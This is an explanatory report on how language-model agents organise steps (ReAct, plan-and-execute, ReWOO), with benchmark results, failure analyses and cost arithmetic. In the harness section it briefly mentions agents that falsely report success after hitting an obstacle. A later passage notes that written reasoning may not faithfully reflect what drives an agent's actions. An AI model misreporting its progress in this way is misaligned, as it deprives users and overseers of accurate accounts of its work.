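# ReAct, plan-and-execute and decomposition in language-model agents, and how errors compound over many steps

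## What an agent is, and what planning and execution mean

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps. It can take actions such as searching the web, running a program, editing a file or querying a database, and it uses the result of each action to choose what to do next. Companies use agents for programming, research and customer support, sometimes on tasks that would take a person a day.

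Developers organise the steps in several ways. In ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In plan-and-execute, it writes the whole plan before carrying it out. Decomposition splits the task into smaller tasks and combines their results, and search methods compare several possible courses of action before the agent commits to a step. With any of these designs, an agent has many chances to make a mistake during a long task, and an early mistake can spoil later work that depends on it.

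### How text becomes action

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context is all the input the model receives, including its instructions, the user's request and anything else a developer has added. Running the function changes nothing in the outside world. The model keeps no memory between runs, so an earlier result can affect a later output only if it appears in the later context.

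*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) uses the example question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" A model without tools can answer only from what it learned in training, and headcounts may have changed since then. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) lists fixed knowledge and imprecise calculation among the limits that led researchers to connect models to outside software.

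The connection works through tool calls, which are structured requests to run another program. The developer puts a description of each tool into the context, with its name, purpose and arguments. When the model outputs a request in the right format, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, called the observation, as text.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the full cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

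1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model produces an output, which is either a final message or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs it and adds both the call and its result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle returns to the second step. It stops when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

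For the headcount question, the first output might be a search for Google's number of employees. The second context holds the question, the search and the number. The second output might be a search for the owner of Instagram. A few rounds later, both headcounts are in the context and the model can write its answer.

The software around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as the model plus the harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a harness needs four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a set of tools; some way to manage what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow its instructions. The last condition addresses a familiar failure, in which an agent hits an obstacle and falsely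 reports success. The simplest such control is a limit on the number of steps. Otani and colleagues allowed their agents at most 30 tool calls per question.

Some harnesses offer web search and can start further agents, as *SkVM* (2026) notes, while others offer little more than reading files, writing files and running commands. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. Differences between harnesses therefore matter for every comparison between agent designs, because a design that scores well may owe part of its score to its harness.

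In an agent, a language model's output determines which step comes next and when the process stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path. A script that always looks up a number for each of two companies and then prints the larger one is a workflow, even if a model performs each lookup.

### Long tasks and long contexts

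The context grows with every step because the harness keeps adding to the prompt. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Bolin writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and may fill the window. Codex deals with this by compaction, in which the harness replaces the history, once it passes a set length, with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far.

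A long task does not necessarily need a long context, because compaction lets a harness work from summaries. Aggressive summarising can, however, drop a detail that later matters. Conversely, a single question about a very long document needs a long context but hardly any steps. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that researchers often confuse. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it requires, whichever system attempts it. Context length is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

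The word "horizon" has two other uses that can cause confusion. Otani and colleagues use "planning horizon" for the number of steps an agent plans before it acts. The evaluation organisation METR uses "time horizon" for the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate such as 50 per cent. A task that takes a person four hours may take an agent thirty steps or three hundred.

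### Reasoning, planning and execution

Models give better answers to many problems when they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. In the original form of this technique, the model reasons only from its stored knowledge, so it can invent a fact and then build on it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) aimed to fix this by interleaving the reasoning with actions and observations. Since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to produce thinking models that reason at length before they answer or act.

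A thought, or piece of reasoning, changes only the context. If the model writes that it needs to find Instagram's owner before it can look up a headcount, nothing outside the context changes, but the next output will depend on that sentence. An action reaches outside the context. Yao and colleagues write the context at step *t* as *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where observations *o* and actions *a* alternate. The trajectory is this list with the thoughts added, continued to the end of the run. Researchers read the trajectory to find where a run went wrong, since the final answer alone seldom shows it.

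Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. Otani and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of tool calls (*a*₁, …, *a*_T), each of which yields an observation when the harness runs it. An agent can plan one call at a time, using every earlier observation, or write the entire sequence from the question alone and then execute it. It can also replan, revising the remaining steps after a failure or an unexpected result. The planner and the executor may be the same model or two different ones.

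### Which steps depend on which

The headcount question has four steps, and not all of them need each other.

| Step | What the agent does | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up Google's headcount | nothing |
| 2 | Finds Instagram's parent company | nothing |
| 3 | Looks up the parent company's headcount | step 2 |
| 4 | Compares the two headcounts | steps 1 and 3 |

Otani and colleagues draw such a plan as a graph, with tool calls as points and dependencies as arrows. Their version uses the basic operations of a knowledge base (two lookups, one hop from Instagram to its owner, one comparison) and has the same shape. They measure that shape by its depth and breadth. Depth is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each needs the one before. Here that chain runs from step 2 through step 3 to step 4, so the depth is 3. Breadth is the number of calls divided by the depth,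 here 4/3, and roughly measures how much of the work could run in parallel. Step 1 only has to finish before step 4, so it can run at the same time as step 2.

The graph also shows which later steps a mistake affects. Suppose step 2 returns Microsoft instead of Meta, and the agent then correctly looks up Microsoft's headcount and compares it with Google's. The agent has compared the wrong pair of companies, so its answer can be right only by luck.

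This kind of error is hard to notice because the headcount of the wrong company looks like an ordinary number, and nothing later on looks broken. Other mistakes are easier to notice. If the agent asks a database for a field named "employees" when the field is really "employee_counts", an example from Otani and colleagues, the lookup can fail outright, and the failure appears in the context as something to fix.

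Catching the error takes an external check, which tests the work against something other than the model's own opinion, such as a program run, a database record or a formal verifier. Anthropic calls it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at every step. In the Microsoft example, an external check would compare the model's claim with an ownership record rather than ask the model whether it is sure. The check also has to test the right claim, because a test of whether Microsoft's headcount matches the database would pass even if the ownership claim were wrong.

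### The tests that recur

Researchers measure agents on shared sets of tasks, and seven of them come up again and again:

- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
- FEVER presents claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
- ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent finds and handles household objects by typing commands.
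- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.
- WebArena sets tasks on working copies of several kinds of website.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent's code change has to pass tests that the agent cannot see.
- Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system, and a test program checks the result.

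These benchmarks differ greatly in how much they can reveal about long tasks. HotpotQA and FEVER tasks are short. When Yao and colleagues ran ReAct on HotpotQA, under 1 per cent of the runs that ended in a correct answer took seven steps, and Otani and colleagues remark that current models can answer many of its questions without tools. WebArena is more demanding, and developers have built elaborate harnesses for it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes one that divides the work among a planner, a part that ties each step to the page, a reviewer and a summariser.

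Scores on the two programming tests should be reported with a date and a version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning a test the company published in 2024. The first is that reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly test cases that reject correct solutions. We can infer little about the other 362 tasks from this share, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. The second is that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some of the tasks, which means it had seen them in training.

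Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test program and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). By October 2026 the best score on version 2.1 in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) was 87.64 per cent. The Terminal-Bench team has since moved to harder tasks. In the same harness, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes 83.8 per cent of version 2.1 and 33.8 per cent of version 3.0.

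### Older roots

Separating planning from execution is much older than language models. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 for work with a mobile robot, described each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it makes true or false. It then searched for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal. If the descriptions were accurate, the plan was correct, whereas a language model's free-text plan has no such guarantee. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, which took shape in the 1990s, a high-level policy picks a subtask and a lower-level policy works on it for many steps before returning control.

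Language-model agents face both problems with looser descriptions of the world and far more varied tasks. This report focuses mainly on how they organise their steps and what happens when a step is wrong.

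## ReAct: alternating reasoning, action and observation

The Codex loop, in which a model requests a tool, reads the result and repeats, has the same structure as ReAct, the method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The name joins "reason" and "act". Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting let a model reason but not look anything up. WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, and SayCan, which picked actions for a robot, acted without writing out their reasoning about the goal. Inner Monologue, a robot system, came closest to combining the two. It added text to the context after each action, but only about the state of the surroundings and what remained to be done, whereas ReAct doesn't limit what the model writes between actions.

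### The method step by step

At each step, an agent chooses an action from a set *A*. In the Wikipedia experiments, Yao and colleagues gave the model three commands. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the entity's article, or the names of five similar entities if there is no article. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the run.

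ReAct enlarges this set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, meaning any text the model might write. At step *t* the model draws its next move *â*ₜ from a probability distribution π(*â*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which depends on the whole context so far. The effect depends on the kind of move:

- A move from *L* is a thought. It brings back no observation, so the new context is simply *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ).
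- A move from *A* is an action. The harness runs it, the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, and the new context is (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁).

In pseudocode, for tasks where thoughts and actions strictly alternate:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to the step limit:
    thought = model(context)
    context = context + thought
    action  = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
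        return answer
    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + action + observation
return no answer
```

The invented run below shows how the loop might handle the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. *G* and *M* stand for the two headcounts.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need two headcounts, Google's and that of Instagram's owner. | `search[Google]` | Opening sentences, no headcount |
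| 2 | The headcount may be further down the page. | `lookup[employees]` | Google has *G* employees |
| 3 | Next I need to know who owns Instagram. | `search[Instagram]` | Instagram belongs to Meta |
| 4 | So the second headcount is Meta's. | `search[Meta Platforms]` | Opening sentences, no headcount |
| 5 | I will look further down again. | `lookup[employees]` | Meta has *M* employees |
| 6 | *G* is larger than *M*. | `finish[Google]` | The run ends |

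The first thought splits the question into parts, the second responds to a search that didn't return the number, and the fourth carries a fact from one observation into the next search. The agent didn't need to know beforehand that Meta owns Instagram, because it chose the fourth search after reading the result of the third. However, it committed to each search without comparing alternatives, and resending the growing history at every step makes long runs expensive.

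Since *L* is unlimited, an agent starting from nothing would have little chance of finding useful sentences by trial and error. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that already had a strong command of language, Google's PaLM-540B, and did not train it further for the main experiments. They showed it the format through worked examples in the prompt, each a complete trajectory in which a person had solved a similar task and typed their thoughts alongside their actions. They used six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more did not help. For the household and shopping tasks, which can take dozens of actions, they included only occasional thoughts in the examples and left the timing of new thoughts to the model.

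### The 2022 experiments

Yao and colleagues built their comparison methods by deleting parts of the same worked examples. Removing the thoughts left a method they called Act, removing the actions and observations left chain-of-thought reasoning, and removing all three left a plain question and answer. They also tested self-consistency, sampling 21 chains of thought for each question and taking the majority answer. The table gives the percentage of PaLM-540B's answers that matched the reference.

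| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act (no thoughts) | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on the majority of chains | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority of chains, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ in one small detail and looking it up helps. On HotpotQA it lost by 2 points and scored slightly below the same model answering directly, without reasoning or search. Adding thoughts to Act raised the score by about 2 points on each test. All of these scores were far below those of the best systems trained specifically for the two tests, which reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

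The combined methods did better because the two sources of knowledge fail in different cases. In one version, the harness switched to the majority vote when ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it switched to ReAct when no answer won at least half of the sampled chains, a sign that the model's stored knowledge was not enough to answer the question. With three to five sampled chains, the combined methods performed as well as the majority vote alone did with 21.

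ReAct's advantage was larger on the longer tasks. Tasks in ALFWorld, the text game about household objects, can take an expert more than 50 steps, and Yao and colleagues tested on 134 games that were new to the model. ReAct's best prompt succeeded in 71 per cent of them, against 45 per cent for the best Act prompt and 37 per cent for BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. The often-quoted gain of 34 points is the difference between ReAct's best prompt and BUTLER. ReAct averaged 57 per cent over six prompts, and its worst prompt scored 48. A fine-tuned GPT-2 had done much better than BUTLER, but Yao and colleagues left it out because its developers had trained it on all the task types together.

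On WebShop, ReAct bought a product meeting every requirement in 40 per cent of 500 tasks. Imitation learning reached 29.1 per cent, imitation plus reinforcement learning 28.7 per cent, and human experts 59.6 per cent. Act, which leaves out the thoughts, scored 30.1 per cent, so the gain of 10 points came almost entirely from adding them.

Thoughts thus added about 2 points on short question-answering runs and 10 to 26 points on tasks with many actions. They probably help more in long runs because they keep a record of the goal and of progress towards it. Yao and colleagues found that without thoughts, the agent failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the room. The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. When Yao and colleagues rewrote the ALFWorld examples so that each thought only restated the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of Inner Monologue,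 the best score fell from 71 to 53 per cent. Agents given these examples often misjudged when a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be.

ReAct prompting gave the worst results of any method on HotpotQA with smaller versions of PaLM, which had 8 and 62 billion parameters, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best method at both sizes, and the 62-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

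### How the runs failed

To understand why ReAct lost on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each of ReAct and chain of thought, and labelled all 200 by hand. Among the incorrect runs they found these causes:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning (hallucination) | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
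| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Right answer in a form the test did not accept | 29% | 28% |

Chain of thought fails mainly by making things up, whereas ReAct can read its facts from a page. Even among correct answers, 14 per cent of chain of thought's relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6 per cent of ReAct's. Despite the zero in the table, ReAct can still hallucinate, as that 6 per cent shows, and a hallucinated thought causes one of the ALFWorld failures that Yao and colleagues publish.

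ReAct's grounding comes with more faulty reasoning. ReAct was wrong on 73 per cent of questions and chain of thought on 71 per cent, so the shares of failures give approximate rates per question. Faulty reasoning led to wrong answers on about a third of all questions for ReAct and about a ninth for chain of thought, while hallucination did so on about 40 per cent for chain of thought. These rates are rough, since shares from a sample of 50 failures can be off by more than ten points. The last row matters less for the comparison because it counts against both methods almost equally.

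One reasoning error was specific to ReAct. The model repeated its previous thought and action, received the same observation, and continued in a loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their decoding method, which always took the most probable next word. The context probably contributes too, since each repetition gives the model another copy of the pattern to continue.

Useless search results also caused trouble, because the model had difficulty recovering and rephrasing its plan. For example, if the agent searches for "parent company of Instagram" and gets back a list of loosely related titles, its next thought has to build on a list that doesn't answer the question. Chain of thought doesn't have this problem because it takes in no outside information. An observation can correct the model's factual errors, but a bad observation enters the context as easily as a good one and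 can mislead the reasoning.

The written thoughts made the agent's mistakes easy to correct. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted the hallucinated sentence from the agent's 17th move and added hints to its 23rd, and the agent then changed course and finished the task. The text of the thoughts influenced what the agent did, at least in that game.

### Does interleaving the thoughts matter?

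ReAct spread quickly, and most of its users thought it helped because the model reasoned between actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested that belief on ALFWorld in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They used the public ReAct code, changed only the two worked examples in the prompt, and ran four models newer than PaLM. The two GPT-3.5 models each played 134 games. To save money, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each played only 60, ten for each of six task types.

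In one variation they gathered each example's thoughts into a single passage at the start. An agent cannot know in advance where it will find an object, so they removed specific locations and changed "Now I find a spraybottle" to "Once I find a spraybottle". Another variation replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase unrelated to the task. In others they reversed the order of the subtasks inside each thought, or supplied examples that showed two failed actions with no advice about what to do next. Finally, they took both examples from a different type of task, so that a request to put an object somewhere came with examples of examining one. The table shows the percentage of games won.

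| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Subtasks in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions, no advice | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

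Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three GPT models, by 17 to 20 points. Claude Opus fell from 56.6 to 50 per cent, but chance could easily produce that difference of four games in 60. Verma and colleagues conclude that interleaving is not the source of ReAct's performance, and the evidence for the GPT models on this game supports that conclusion.

Their second conclusion, that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, is weaker. The GPT models did about as well with placebo thoughts as with real ones, or better, but Claude Opus, which handled the original prompt best, dropped from 56.6 to 30 per cent (16 fewer games out of 60). The GPT models had trouble with the format from the start. After a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct produced an invalid action 40 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80 per cent. GPT-4's success rate of 23.3 per cent is also far below the 78.4 per cent that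 Yao and colleagues had reported for an older GPT-3 model, using their best set of prompts. If a model performs poorly with a prompt, almost any change to the prompt may help, so it is hard to tell from that model's results what good thoughts contribute.

The last row of the table shows the most striking result. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success on the two-object task fell from 52 to 9 per cent when the examples showed only one object. All the ALFWorld tasks share the same rules and most of the same actions, and a person who had seen someone put one object on a shelf could put away two. Replacing 36 words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6 to 1.6 per cent, although GPT-3.5 Instruct's did not fall. Verma and colleagues think the models copy the pattern of a nearby example instead of reasoning about the task.

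This dependence on examples from the same task is not specific to ReAct. When Verma and colleagues put GPT-3.5 Turbo's thoughts at the start and took both examples from another task, success fell from 46.6 to 10.4 per cent. The weakness therefore lies in learning a procedure from a couple of examples, wherever the thoughts are placed.

This critique does not address several parts of the ReAct argument. In every variation the agent still acted, read the observation and chose its next action, so the experiment does not test whether an agent should react to what it finds. It also covers only one game, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. ALFWorld suits advice written in advance because the steps for one type of task barely change between games. The agent finds the object, takes it and carries it to its place. In the headcount question, however, the agent needs a thought that turns "Instagram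 belongs to Meta" into the next search, and no one can write that thought in advance without already knowing the owner. Interleaved thoughts might therefore help more in question answering, though the gain over Act on HotpotQA in 2022 was small as well.

### Models trained to reason between tool calls

Developers soon began to train the loop into models instead of prompting for it. Hu and colleagues describe two stages in this change. In 2023 and 2024, researchers fine-tuned models on recorded trajectories, and FireAct showed that interleaved examples of reasoning and action could greatly improve smaller open models. But recorded trajectories give a model little practice in exploring or recovering from errors, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning. Search-R1 used it to train a model on reasoning mixed with searches, and the model learned to search more effectively than models trained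 only by imitation.

The large laboratories followed the same route. OpenAI trained its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini to use tools inside their chain of thought. In its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, OpenAI tells developers not to ask these models for extra planning before each call, because the models already reason before calling tools and the request may make results worse. Anthropic first gave its Claude models a "think" tool, a tool call whose only purpose was to make room for reasoning, much as ReAct treats a thought as a kind of action. It later added a note recommending the models' built-in reasoning in most cases.

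By late 2026, reasoning between tool calls had become the default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, it is automatic on every Claude model that sets its own amount of reasoning, and developers cannot switch reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. The model may skip reasoning on simple requests, much as the 2022 prompts for ALFWorld left the timing of thoughts to the model.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the difference with a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one trace, the model reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator and a database in turn and answers. In the other, it also reasons after each result, noting that the revenue is $7,500 before it queries the database and working out the 44 per cent difference before it answers. Both traces contain the same two calls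 and reach the same answer, since nothing in this simple task needed correcting. The extra reasoning would be more useful if the calculator returned an error or the database returned an implausible average, because the model could reconsider before its next call.

Worked examples have become much less important. In guidance that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, OpenAI advised users of its reasoning models to try a prompt without examples first. For its current models, OpenAI recommends stating the goal, the constraints and the form of the output, "without prescribing every intermediate step". It also suggests that developers define what counts as finished and how the model should verify its work. The failure that Verma and colleagues exposed, which came from supplying the wrong example trajectories, is much less likely when developers write none.

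Some prompts still include examples. The o3 guide recommends them where a model struggles to fill in a tool's arguments, such as search patterns with many special characters, and Otani and colleagues put demonstrations in their planning prompts in 2026. Training has not eliminated planning mistakes. OpenAI warns that o3 can make tool calls in the wrong order, for instance by creating a file in a folder that does not exist yet, and suggests writing the correct order into the instructions.

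Researchers still use the name ReAct for harnesses that choose one tool at a time, and often use these harnesses as baselines for new designs. *GenDAG* (2026), a paper on an image-making agent, reports a November 2026 comparison in which ReAct scored about the same as a planned graph of steps but used more tokens.

### Whether the thoughts still matter

Like ReAct, current models keep earlier thoughts in the context within a single request, provided the developer's software sends the reasoning back along with each tool result. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reports that doing so raised results on SWE-bench by about 3 per cent with the same prompt and setup. This modest gain reflects only the benefit of seeing the reasoning from earlier calls, since the models in both conditions could reason before every call. Much of that earlier reasoning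 may be recoverable from the actions and observations that remain in the context.

In 2022 people could read the thoughts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now shows users the raw reasoning of its commercial models. Anthropic returns it encrypted, with either a summary by a different model or no readable text. The raw reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is readable, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep it after a tool call until the final answer arrives.

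In ALFWorld, a person made a failing run succeed by rewriting two of the agent's thoughts, but this is no longer possible on most commercial models. Anthropic requires developers to return the reasoning unmodified, and on its newest models the service can reject a request if an earlier message has been edited. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's service drops a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the text before it. Users who want to correct such an agent have to send a new message.

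According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), the ReAct loop does not establish that the written reasoning faithfully explains the computation behind an action. The placebo results give some reason for the same caution, since the GPT models acted about as well after thoughts that contained nothing relevant. Yao and colleagues presented readable reasoning as one of ReAct's main benefits, and it is still useful for tracing errors. For example, a thought naming Microsoft as Instagram's owner would show a reader where to look.

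Newer Claude models separate two jobs that a ReAct thought used to do together. Hidden reasoning guides the next step, and the model may write a short progress update for the user before a tool call, for example that it has found the cause of a bug and is about to edit a file. These updates help the user follow the work, but they only describe it, and a mistaken update can look as convincing as a correct one.

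## Plan-and-execute: writing the plan before acting

A ReAct agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. In a plan-and-execute design, a model first writes the steps, and the system then carries them out. Developers chose this design to make the model consider the whole task before its first action and to reduce the number of model calls.

These systems share five parts, and most of the differences between them lie in how they fill each one:

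- The planner is a language model that turns the request into steps.
- The plan format may be plain sentences, a list of tool calls, or a graph showing which calls depend on which.
- The executor carries out the steps. It can be ordinary code that runs tool calls, or a second model that turns each step into actions.
- The replanning trigger is the condition under which the planner revises the plan. Some systems have none.
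- A final model call reads the results and writes the answer.

A planning agent can still use what the tools return. In the notation of Otani and colleagues, where *q* is the question and π is the model, an agent that revises its plan after step *k* draws the new plan from π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ). A step-by-step agent would draw its next action from the same history. Both designs can therefore use the same observations, but the planning agent does so later.

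### Planning within a single answer

The simplest version uses no tools. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from the known trick of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. They tried it on 100 school arithmetic problems with a GPT-3 model, which got 46 wrong. It misunderstood 27 problems, skipped a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. To reduce the skipped steps, they replaced the phrase with an instruction to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and then carry it out. A longer version also told the model to extract the relevant variables and take care over intermediate results.

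| Prompt | Average accuracy on six arithmetic tests (%) | Skipped a step | Miscalculated | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 70.4 | 12 | 7 | 27 |
| Plan, then solve | 72.9 | 10 | 7 | 26 |
| Plan, then solve, with the extra instructions | 76.7 | 7 | 5 | 27 |

The last three columns count errors among the 100 problems. Asking for a plan added 2.5 points, and the extra instructions added another 3.8. Those instructions seem to help only when combined with a plan, since telling the model to extract variables without planning lowered its score on one of the tests from 56.4 to 50.5 per cent. Planning did not reduce misunderstandings, the largest group of errors, because a model that has misread the question will plan an answer to the wrong question.

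### ReWOO: placeholders for results not yet known

A plan that uses tools has to refer to information the planner does not have yet. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) solved this with placeholders. The planner labels the result of each step #E1, #E2 and so on, and later steps can use those labels as inputs. The tools, called workers, fill in the results, and a final model call, the solver, writes the answer from the plan and all the results.

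For the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, a ReWOO plan could look like this:

```
Plan: Find the article on Google.
#E1 = Wikipedia[Google]
Plan: Read Google's headcount from the article.
#E2 = LLM[How many employees does Google have? Context: #E1]
Plan: Find the article on Instagram.
#E3 = Wikipedia[Instagram]
Plan: Identify the company that owns Instagram.
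#E4 = LLM[Which company owns Instagram? Context: #E3]
Plan: Find the article on that company.
#E5 = Wikipedia[#E4]
Plan: Read that company's headcount.
#E6 = LLM[How many employees does #E4 have? Context: #E5]
```

`Wikipedia` is a search, and `LLM` is a separate call to a language model whose only input is the text in the brackets. The harness runs the lines in order. When the fourth line returns "Meta", the harness puts that word wherever #E4 appears, so the fifth line becomes a search for Meta. This lets the planner write the fifth line before the name of Instagram's owner has been looked up. The solver then compares #E2 with #E6.

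This plan uses five model calls (the planner, three `LLM` workers and the solver), while the ReAct run in the previous section used six steps. ReWOO's saving comes mostly from shorter prompts, since none of them includes the whole history.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO answered 42.4 per cent correctly and ReAct 40.8 per cent, but ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) per question against ReAct's 9,800. Across six public tests, Xu and colleagues report 64 per cent fewer tokens and an accuracy gain of 4.4 points, though their results table gives an average gain of only 2.6 points. The token saving ranged from 24 per cent on StrategyQA to 80 per cent on HotpotQA, where the prompt contained six worked examples that ReAct sent again at every step.

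Neither method always improved accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the same model answered 80.6 per cent correctly with no tools, but only 66.6 per cent using ReWOO and 59.4 per cent using ReAct.

In another test, every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 40.8 points, to zero, and ReWOO's fell by 29.2 points, to about 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues call ReWOO relatively robust to tool failure, and it did do better than ReAct, which tended to alternate between tools until it ran out of room. ReWOO's solver still gave answers, presumably from the model's stored knowledge, but they were right far less often than the 37.8 per cent the model reached when asked directly.

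Xu and colleagues also labelled 100 failed HotpotQA runs of each method, allowing more than one label per run:

| Problem in the failed run | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning went astray | 76 | 51 |
| Search found nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Run exceeded the context window | 18 | 0 |
| Evidence was right but the answer was wrong | 3 | 11 |
| Question was faulty or ambiguous | 17 | 17 |

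ReWOO avoided many of the loops and digressions that bad search results caused in ReAct. But it gathered useless evidence more often than ReAct did, and its solver more often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

### What resending the history costs

The token saving follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, tool descriptions, examples and the question) has *S* tokens, and each tool call adds *m* tokens of reasoning, request and result. A ReAct agent that makes *k* tool calls needs *k* + 1 model calls, the last of which writes the answer. The first call reads *S* tokens, the second *S* + *m*, and the last *S* + *km*. The total input is

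(*k* + 1)*S* + *m* · *k*(*k* + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With a single plan, the planner reads *S* tokens and the solver reads at most *S* + *km*, so the total is at most 2*S* + *km*, which grows linearly with *k*. This total excludes tokens read by any workers that are themselves language models.

Most model providers now offer prompt caching. They store their processing of a prompt and, if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, charge a reduced rate for that part. This suits a ReAct loop well because each prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end. The table assumes *S* = 3,000, *m* = 500 and a cached rate of one tenth of the full price. The last column converts cached tokens into their full-price equivalent.

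| Tool calls | Single plan | Loop, no caching | Loop, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 60,500 | 13,250 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 168,000 | 28,500 |
| 40 | 26,000 | 533,000 | 74,000 |

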